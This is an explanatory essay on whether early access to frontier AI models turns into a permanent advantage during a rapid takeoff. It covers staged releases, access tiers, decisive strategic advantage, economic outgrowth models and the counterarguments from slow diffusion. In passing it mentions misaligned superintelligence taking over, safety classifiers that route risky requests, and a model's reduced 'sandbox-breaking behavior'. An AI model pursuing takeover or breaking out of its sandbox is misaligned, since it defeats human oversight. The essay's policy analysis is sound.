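# Whether early access to the most capable AI becomes permanent advantage during a rapid takeoff

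## Who gets the newest AI first, and why a fast takeoff raises the stakes

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, released the most capable model it had built, Claude Mythos Preview, to only roughly fifty organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which is useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners and describes the purpose as giving their defenders "a head start". On June 9 the company released a newer model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to its customers generally, with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

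An access allocation is a decision about who may use an AI model, when, how much and on what terms. General release is the point at which any ordinary paying customer can use the model, even if some functions stay restricted, and early access is use before then. At the present pace of progress, a few weeks of early access might be only a modest commercial advantage. People disagree about how much it would matter in a rapid takeoff, a period in which AI capability rises so fast that what used to be years of progress happens in months. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Some expect that whoever has the newest model at such a time will stay ahead permanently. Others expect the lead to fade as rivals buy, copy or rediscover the same ability. Still others think developers can safely start with narrow access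 and widen it later.

### The usual order

A developer's own staff get a new model first, as soon as it is worth using. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the April 7 date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. These weeks may matter most to the argument about takeoff, because the people who have the model then are the ones who build its successor.

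Government testers usually get access next, if the developer agrees. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. A developer could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners receive it, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly creates no licensing requirement. Britain's access also depends on developers' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give their new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a state testing body. By November the institute was again testing an Anthropic model before release, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives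 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

Selected partners get access next. Anthropic chose the Mythos partners for their role in security, but developers also let favoured customers try a model for ordinary business before launch. Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe, during early testing of Fable 5, made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, and that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. The claim comes from a launch announcement and may be overstated, but it gives an idea of what an early customer might gain over a competitor who has to wait.

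General customers get access next, and users of open-weight models get it last. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so others can run it without the developer's permission. Some models' weights may never be published. Anthropic sells Mythos and Fable as hosted services, so people who want weights of similar ability have to wait until another developer trains a comparable model and publishes it.

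### What "access" can mean

A company can make a model widely available while restricting what most customers can do with it. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has a restricted release, but Fable customers can use it only with safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and route them to an older model. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. In tests of offensive hacking, however, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress.

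The same split shows in the successors of November 2026. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for the general version and 75.3% for the restricted one. So a general customer loses very little ability in ordinary technical work but nearly all of it in hacking. This matters for takeoff because Fable 5's classifiers did not cover AI research as such. The closest subject they covered was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's ability. Those classifiers would not have forced a laboratory that wanted help with its experiments to use the restricted version.

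Limited computing capacity also restricts access. Fable 5 was part of Anthropic's subscription plans for only two weeks at launch; after that, the company planned to charge subscribers extra until it had enough capacity to restore the model to the plans. High prices also limit heavy use. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for partners and other participants would buy 800 billion output tokens if they spent it on nothing else. Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster at double the price.

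*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a person has access to AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on a user's behalf, from how good those agents are and how many the person can run. Running many agents lets a user try several approaches to a problem at once, which they compare to directing a workforce. Several weaker agents can sometimes beat one stronger agent, though the returns may fall off sharply when the agents are all alike. A user with the second-best model and a lot of computing power is therefore not obviously worse off than one with the best model and little computing power.

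Holding a model's weights gives a user the most control. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their launch, and later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations once the US government had approved. Nobody can suspend access for a user who has the weights on their own machines. But open weights do not make users equal. Sharp and colleagues point out that once weights are published, computing power, engineering capacity and expertise become the scarce inputs, and actors with more resources have more of all three.

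### A head start or lock-in

A head start is a lead that lasts a limited time unless something renews or enlarges it. Lock-in occurs when an allocation outlasts its original reason because of the advantages it gave its holders. Duration alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a ten-year restriction isn't lock-in if the danger that justified it also lasts ten years.

If early users had only a head start, latecomers with the same model should reach the same results after a similar period of work, and the early users' lead in market share or technology should shrink. Under lock-in, the gap would persist or grow even after everyone had the model, and it could be traced to things the early users acquired while they alone had access, such as money, chips, data or a say in the rules. It would also be a sign of lock-in if the restriction remained after its stated reason no longer applied,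 while those who benefited from it defended it.

The Mythos case fits the head-start pattern for most uses. Anthropic withheld the model in April because it did not have safeguards it trusted, said it hoped to release the capability once it did, and released it about two months later at less than half the price. The evidence on the hacking functions fits either a temporary head start or a lasting advantage. In November, seven months after the first partners got access, only vetted organizations could use these functions, but Anthropic says the danger remains, and outside organizations can now apply. There would be stronger evidence of a lasting advantage if Anthropic turned away qualified applicants when anyone could get the same ability elsewhere, or if the first partners kept an edge over later ones that their own skill and effort could not explain.

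Temporary leads have sometimes produced permanent gains. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite Russia, which increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology. Russia kept the land after its technological advantage ended, and they attribute much of the modern state's power to that land. For early access to AI to have a similar effect, early users would need an equivalent of land, an asset they could take while only they had the model and keep once others got it.

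### Which decisions can wait for better advice

One argument for not deciding now how to share the benefits of advanced AI is that people could later ask AI far more capable than themselves how to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more general version of this argument, which concludes that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it would take over and no other preparation would matter. If it is aligned, people could use it to solve their remaining problems.

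They accept the reply for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, spending more today on searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value. They think nanotechnology will also probably come late enough for most of the preparation to wait.

Relying on later AI to solve these problems fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a group of people might use AI of intermediate ability to entrench its control over a country or an AI company. A wiser system that came later could not restore the balance, most obviously because the same group would control it. Relying on later AI also fails when the chance to act passes early. Precedents set now may persist, as the last significant international agreement on outer space has for nearly 60 years, effectively unchanged. Political leaders and chief executives serve for years, so whoever is in office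 when a takeoff starts may still be there when it ends. Parties are also more willing to agree to share power before they know who will have it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it an open question who will get to consult superhuman AI. It could be the leaders of the AI companies, influential groups within one country, or a much wider public, perhaps through open weights. They worry that if only a small group has such advice, others may find it hard to hold that group to account. Deciding who gets access is harder to postpone than most decisions. Anyone who asks the system who should have access must already have it, and therefore has an interest in the answer. The developer's staff will also have the system from the first day, whether or not anyone has chosen that arrangement.

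Even people with formal authority may get access late. When the paper appeared in 2025, civil servants on sensitive work in the US and Britain could not easily use the strongest publicly available models because of procurement rules and worries about confidentiality. A government can therefore have early access to models for testing but still be among the last to use them in its own work.

The argument has limits, some of which appear in the same paper. The paper favors wide access to advice but makes exceptions for dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons, so it doesn't support releasing everything to everyone. It also suggests that countries might agree to delay sending probes beyond the Solar System to gain time for better advice. A provisional access rule could work in the same way, provided that the first holders cannot extend it by themselves. The AI's character also matters,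 because a system that refused to help its users grab power would weaken the link between early access and control over what comes after.

### The arithmetic of a head start

How much this matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not bring "a century in a decade", meaning a hundred years of technological progress at the recent rate in ten years or fewer. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because models run more efficiently (about tenfold) and on more hardware (about 2.5-fold). This barely affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, the total would start to grow at close to the AI rate. In their model, a century in a decade requires research effort to rise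 about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, where AI effort grows fivefold a year, research effort rises about ten million-fold.

That leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and scarce equipment, though it is based on trends from early 2025 and assumes that AI can substitute for researchers in most of their work. They are less sure about AI improving its own software, which would produce the sharpest acceleration, and give that process roughly even odds of sustaining itself.

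Now take a laboratory that has sole use of a model for two months. At today's pace it covers two months of ground in that time. If the model lets it work ten times faster, it covers twenty. How far it pulls ahead depends on everyone else, and the calculation is short. Let $T$ be the months of sole use, $h$ the holder's research speed and $o$ the speed of the others, both as multiples of today's. The lead that the holder gains, in months of progress at today's pace, is

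$$T \times (h - o).$$

| Holder's speed | Others' speed | Holder covers | Others cover | Lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 months | 2 months | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 months | 2 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 5 | 20 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 10 | 20 months | 20 months | 0 |

Early access can become a permanent advantage only if the holder can use the model for research and others don't speed up equally with their own models. A developer might meet both conditions, but a bank that uses early access to repair its software doesn't meet the first and probably isn't trying to.

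These sources contain little evidence that a new model multiplies the speed of a whole research programme, and some evidence against it. In the first weeks of internal use, staff at Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions of its own. On closer inspection the large claims "have not held up", according to the system card passages collected in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. That was one model in early 2026, and stronger ones have followed. Anthropic later reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to accelerate aspects of drug design around tenfold, but the $h$ in the formula refers to the whole programme. If a step that takes up half of a project becomes ten times faster and the rest stays the same, the project takes 55% of its former time, a gain of less than twofold.

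Institutions, meanwhile, do not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the last century's technology arrived at its actual pace, but that people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of their usual waking time. Periods of early access can be converted in the same way. If progress were ten times faster, the government's 30 days with a model would cover ten months of progress at today's rate. A bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would require a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days, covering up to twenty months of progress. The six weeks that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview would cover more than a year. A delay that gives testers barely enough time could therefore give the developer a large lead, if the developer keeps using the model for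 research during testing.

Acceleration puts the holder further ahead without making its lead last longer. Suppose the holder works at ten times today's speed for two months before the others get the model and reach the same speed. They are then eighteen months of progress behind, but can cover that ground in 1.8 months. To keep more than that, the holder would have to use the gap to become lastingly faster than its followers, or take something in those few weeks that they could not later take back.

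## The case that first access becomes permanent

People who expect first access to become permanent have a chain of events in mind, and several writers have each supplied part of it. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Early access yields large gains. Whoever has the model first can do research, production or security work that others can't yet match.
2. The gains buy more capability. The holder spends them on chips, better models or factories, and starts the next round further ahead.
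3. Rivals cannot copy the gains in time. They may catch up eventually, but by then the holder has moved on or has something they can't take back.
4. Holders gain political influence, through money or because governments come to depend on their services.
5. Holders then prevent redistribution, or outlast the attempts at it.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. If every step had an 80% chance of following from the last, all five would happen about a third of the time. But rivals only have to fail until the holder owns an asset that they can't recover, and a holder that could overpower everyone else would not need the political steps.

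### From world domination to outgrowing the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He suggests that a group with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. The resulting order "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies kept challengers from emerging inside it. He doesn't think singletons are bad by definition. A democratic world republic would count as one, and forming it before anybody won the race could distribute the benefits more fairly.

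Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the lead itself a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, lists what determines whether a project gets one. A fast takeoff widens the gap between projects, the spread of ideas narrows it, and a government might regulate the leader or expropriate its winnings. Leading technology projects have often been only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom argues that such a gap could be enough for a decisive advantage if capability is accelerating, because a project that begins its takeoff just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

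Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the same post that small groups with a technological advantage usually lose it, because they still do research more slowly than the rest of the world and usually gain more by selling a technology than by keeping it to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and thought this conceivable but unlikely. His figure depends on the size of the team, so by the same reasoning a developer that spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase.

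Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, answered the objection with a toy model. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published. The other projects together may discover far more than the leader does, but they can't read one another's secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most discoveries to work with. To stay ahead, the leader only has to keep more secrets than any other single project.

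Kokotajlo thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. In naval warfare, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the earlier pace. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

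The toy model depends heavily on secrecy. Kokotajlo notes that England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He expects AI projects to leak less than whole economies do, and he imagines the leading companies going quiet and relying on investors' money for years. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead sold their models, which lets rivals study them, though they hold back the newest ones for weeks or months. The toy model probably fits that period before release better than it fits the companies as a whole.

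These arguments are about a group that could take over the world by force. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a country could reach the same position without threatening anyone, just by growing faster. Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow at the same rate it stays eight times the size. But suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson thinks growth might then speed up continuously, and he illustrates it with the equation

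$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is a constant. On this curve the growth rate is $kY$, so it rises in proportion to output, and the larger economy always grows faster. Davidson calls the piece speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

The equation can also be used to measure a head start. If two countries follow the same growth curve, the smaller always reaches the larger one's output after the same delay, but the ratio of their outputs changes. If the follower is $L$ months behind and the leader's output currently takes $D$ months to double, the leader's output is $1 + L/(2D)$ times the follower's.

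| Leader's output doubles every | Leader's relative size, follower 2 months behind | Leader's relative size, follower 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 1.08 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 13 |
| 1 week | 5.3 | 53 |

A two-month lead gives the leader very little advantage here while the economy takes a year to double. Even with weekly doubling, it makes the leader about five times as large as the follower, far short of the more than 99% of world output Davidson has in mind. So a short period of early access would produce such dominance only if the holder used it to lengthen the lead, as the second premise requires.

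Davidson raises several objections himself, and they weaken the claim considerably. Because countries trade, the competition is between trading blocs. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the US share now, would lose to a bloc of all the others, so it would first need more than half. He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The leader would also suffer if it stopped trading, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But it might accept even a fall in output to a third of its previous level if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster.

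Davidson sees copying as a bigger obstacle for the leader. A country that sells access to its AI lets others train their models on the outputs, and buyers can take its robots apart. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. The leader's AI companies would also compete to sell their services to foreign factories, which hold most of the world's machines and workers, so much of the new manufacturing would happen abroad. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it worked hard to block the spread of technology, including by banning many profitable sales by its own companies. He thinks a bloc of allies might do this to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do it after a coup.

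Accelerating growth wouldn't last forever either, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. But Davidson argues that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, much as Russia took and kept land in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. The scale would be far larger, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have them when everyone else had the same technology.

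### When money can buy work

Rudolf Laine's essay on capital, AGI and human ambition, published on his blog No Set Gauge, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that one country outgrows another. Laine argues that money is now surprisingly bad at buying talent, because funders struggle to recognize it and the most talented people often want something other than money. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to powered flight. Once AI can do the work, investors won't need to find brilliant researchers, because anyone with enough chips can run many copies of an AI that is just as good. Newcomers would then lose their main advantage over people who are already rich. Workers would lose their leverage too. Laine thinks modern states look after their citizens partly because they need a skilled workforce, and a state that ran on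 AI would have less reason to respond to strikes.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, argues that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers, so every fortune will grow at the same rate and people will keep their relative places indefinitely. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives a reason to expect the gaps to grow. It cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. In an introduction to the essay, Dwarkesh Patel writes that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality", with the heirs of today's most patient AI investors owning most of the wealth.

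Laine describes a world in which anyone who can pay for the chips can run the best AI, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone restricting access. Early access would matter because it helps decide who owns the capital when human labour loses its value. If he is right, releasing every model to everybody on the same day wouldn't prevent a permanent hierarchy. A bank with two months of early access would also be a poor example of the danger, since the access adds only a little to the bank's existing fortune, whereas a developer's shareholders might go from modest to enormous wealth in the same period.

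Whether such fortunes last depends partly on politics. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, agree that capital's share of income may rise greatly, and they classify the main proposals for redistributing it. Laine's hierarchy would be permanent only if governments adopted none of these proposals, or adopted them too late.

### Why access might narrow

Bostrom and Kokotajlo mostly wrote about a leader that keeps its AI to itself. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in two 2026 essays that outsiders may lose access even when developers want to sell it to them. His *Cut Off* identifies three pressures that strengthen one another.

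Security is the most familiar reason to restrict access. Fear of misuse already leads developers to stage their releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, gives them a commercial reason as well. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. A company with only about six months to earn back its research costs before somebody distills its model will want to know who its customers are, and Leicht expects stricter identity checks and rules that depend on the customer's country.

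Scarce computing capacity strengthens this case. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but an AI company needs chips for every answer its model gives. Leicht accepts that a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, but argues that the best model keeps getting more expensive and that anyone whose rivals use it needs it too. If capacity runs short, the US government might also require developers to serve American buyers first, as advocates have already proposed for chips.

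Government involvement could narrow access further, because a government can also use security controls on access for other purposes. An intelligence agency that knows of unpatched software flaws would want to find out, before a new model's public release, which of them the model can detect. Leicht expects the Trump administration, which bargains by linking unrelated issues, to use AI access as leverage in disputes over trade and other matters.

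He then describes how a typical release might work under all three pressures. The model goes first to the US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American firms, and then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else gets it a few months later, often with usage limits and only inside approved vendors' products. By the time access is fully open, the next model has started going through the same stages. He therefore sees a recurring delay, while a supporter of staged release might see a series of separate precautions.

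The events of spring 2026 support part of this account. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners for the April launch of Mythos Preview, all of them American. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a similarly limited preview of a model for cyber defence, which a source told Axios was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI soon built a wider programme, Daybreak, around its models. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the programme as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully gated.

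But OpenAI withheld less from outsiders than Anthropic did. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, which it sold more widely. The restricted version also has fewer guardrails, which a benchmark score may not reflect. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was Anthropic's most advanced model, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune at the launch. Customers outside Project Glasswing had to wait two months for a model of the same class, even for ordinary business.

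### How a two-month lag could add up

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, applies the argument to whole countries. He observes that by late May a small group of American firms had a head start of about two months. They had reportedly used it only to defend against cyberattacks, though early media reports said the National Security Agency might be using Mythos offensively. He worries about later models that could also speed up research, improve production or help with corporate espionage. If foreign firms got each of these two months late, he thinks, the effects "could quickly compound". (Leicht calls the model of April 2026 "Claude Mythos 5", but it was Mythos Preview; Mythos 5 came out in June. He also calls Daybreak a model, but it is a programme.)

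A firm's early access gives it a growing advantage if it keeps something from each period of sole use. A constant delay isn't enough by itself, because a firm that always gets new models two months late does in August what its favoured competitor did in June, and stays two months behind. Suppose two firms share a market equally, and with every new model the favoured firm wins 5% of the other's remaining customers. If those customers stay once both firms have the model, the other firm's share of the market falls from 50% to about 30% after ten models, although the delay is still two months. If they go back each time, the market returns to an equal split.

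Leicht gives two reasons why losses of this kind could be common. In cyber conflict, financial trading and services sold at large scale, one side's AI competes more or less directly against the other's, so no fixed level of ability is good enough. He also doubts that countries can rely on fast followers, developers that reach a capability soon after the leader and at lower cost, because computing power is getting more expensive and Chinese firms seem to be publishing fewer of their models. The argument is convincing for trading and hacking, but much less so for a hospital or a machine-tool maker, whose customers mostly care whether the product works.

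He argues that countries would fall behind permanently partly because of the lag and partly because of how they respond to it. By his count, 193 countries have no frontier AI developer, and he is most concerned about the middle powers, which have advanced economies but no prospect of matching American AI. A middle power that fears being cut off may decide to rely on domestic models and require its government to buy them. Its firms then work with worse tools and lose customers abroad, so it has to protect more industries. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries for a time and later re-entered world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that sheltered itself during a takeoff would be growing more slowly, and re-entry would become more painful every year.

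Leicht calls the result a permanent periphery. People there might live well by present standards and keep getting richer, but they would have little to offer the leading countries in trade and little say in what those countries did. He assumes, without offering evidence, that AI progress continues and that American developers capture most of the gains. Although he calls the periphery permanent, he thinks countries could bargain for access, for example by hosting American data centres, and he urges them to.

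### Who could hold on to an early lead

The argument is much stronger for some holders of early access than for others. A developer can use the model to build its successor. A customer can earn money with it, but depends on the developer for continued access. A state can compel both if they are within its reach.

| Premise | Developer | Customer | State with a leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
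| 1. Large gains | Yes, if the model speeds up AI research | Some, mainly in its existing business | Yes, if its agencies actually use the model |
| 2. Gains buy capability | Yes, above all the next model | Weakly; money can't guarantee the next early access | Yes, through public funds and control over chips |
| 3. Rivals can't copy in time | Uncertain; other developers are close | Mostly no; rivals soon buy the same model | Possible, but it must block its own firms' sales |
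| 4. Political influence | Likely to grow | Mostly what it had before | Has it already |
| 5. No redistribution | Only if its government allows it | Can keep what it earned, subject to tax | Decides at home; others can't tax it |

In an appendix to his Forethought paper, Davidson describes how a single developer might get through all five steps. In his scenario, the company automates AI research first, makes a burst of progress, and uses its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. This gives it a monopoly on frontier AI for months or years. Meanwhile, it lobbies, fights antitrust cases and tries to make the government over-reliant on its services. It also has an advantage over a country, because one company can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up.

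The company would have the most difficulty overtaking the rest of the world in physical capital. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world's productive capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to reach $512 trillion. If its monopoly lasted nine months after that first trillion, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson initially doubted this would happen because he expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so the company would need nine years. He later added that the estimate should assume the stronger AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, which makes the outcome more plausible, though he still describes it as unlikely.

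A developer also has to stay ahead of other developers, and in 2026 the lead was short. OpenAI's roughly equivalent cyber model came out a month after Mythos Preview. Axios reported that one major test put Mythos narrowly ahead, but a narrow lead over one competitor is not a monopoly. Both companies restricted their strongest cyber models, so outsiders gained less from this competition than they might have. A small group of developers could therefore stay ahead of everyone else even if no single developer achieves a lasting lead.

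Customers are in a much weaker position. Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June 2, when Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations. Fixing these flaws is valuable, but it mostly prevents losses, and fixes to shared software also help competitors who use it. OpenAI forbids users of its trusted-access programme to share or sell that access to third parties or build it into products for their own customers. If a customer made large profits from a model, the developer could raise the price of the next one or offer it to someone else first.

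It could also lose access altogether, and a government may make that decision instead of the developer. Leicht writes that the Trump administration used its export-control powers in a cybersecurity dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to Claude Fable 5. A foreign company that had rebuilt its business around the model would have had little recourse.

Some early customers, though, also develop AI or supply its developers. The Glasswing partners include Google, which develops its own frontier models, Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power. Such a company can use what it learns to build better AI or to strengthen its hold on something developers need, so premise 2 may well be true of it. A bank or a payments company has no comparable way to turn a head start into the next model.

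Most governments are also customers, who buy access from foreign companies and can lose it in the same way. The United States is in a different position, as China would be if its developers took the lead. Leicht points out that the US government could tax or expropriate its laboratories, or halt AI development altogether. It can also restrict exports, which makes it the holder of early access best placed to keep rivals from copying. The June order sets up a voluntary framework, so the government's formal powers over new models are weaker than Leicht suggests when he describes the order as giving it exclusive access for up to 30 days.

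A state may still waste an early lead. Its civil servants may not be able to use the best models, and its companies will want to sell abroad even when its security agencies object. The case for permanence is most convincing when a developer and its government want the same thing, so that the company keeps building better models and the state keeps them from foreign rivals. If they disagree, the government can tax the company or close its export markets, and the company would have to win that dispute to keep its lead.

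## The case that early leads fade

People who expect early leads to fade dispute two of the premises above. They doubt that early access yields large gains quickly, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also think rivals will probably copy the gains in time, because any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper and competitors learn from whatever the leader sells. On this view, whoever gets a new model first has a temporary advantage, limited to roughly what they can do with it in the months before rivals catch up.

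### Slow absorption by the first users

The best-known version of the argument about slow change comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies these stages to law. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

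In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, many steps after its development. They therefore think policymakers should worry less about how fast capability rises and more about deployment. They say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

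If they are right, a bank that gets a model in April still has to build tools, check them, retrain staff and change its procedures. If this takes two years, a competitor that starts in June finishes two months later, and neither bank gains much for most of that time.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At the top of that range, a firm that got the full gain two months before its competitors would be ahead by about 0.15% of a year's output. These are averages for an economy that barely uses AI at work, so a firm that uses it heavily could gain much more.

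Narayanan compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories, which required owners to reorganise their businesses. He also argues that AI has little left to learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This last point partly supports the opposing case, because if useful experience comes only from use, the first users start gaining it before others do and may keep some of it when everyone else gets the model.

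*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption so far fits both views. Evidence on whether firms absorb each new model faster than the last would be more informative. An AI system that can operate a company's existing software might require much less reorganisation than electric motors did.

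The argument from slow absorption also applies much better to banks and hospitals than to AI developers, whose researchers already organise their work around models and can start using a new one immediately. Slow absorption therefore does little to erode a developer's lead, which is the lead that matters most in a takeoff and fades only if other developers catch up.

### Falling prices

Other developers catch up partly because training a model to the same level of ability costs less every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the fall in training costs to better hardware and better algorithms. The chips used for machine learning have doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. For image recognition, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months.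 Training a program to classify images from a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Using a model of a given ability gets cheaper too. Some evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared open-weight models with older closed models of similar hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these average costs for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

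| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's model came out five months after Opus 4.5 and did the same hacking tasks for about a forty-fifth of the price. The comparison covers only tasks that were easy for both models, and it uses the developers' advertised prices, which include any profit. But a customer who went without Opus 4.5 could soon buy much the same ability for far less.

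Some users don't even need to buy capable AI from a developer. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

Many customers seem content with AI that is less capable than the latest models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. Axios adds that most corporate work doesn't require the smartest model available. The ranking overstates the shift because, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

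### Copying the leader

A developer can save still more by learning from a competitor. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and some used several times less computing power. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

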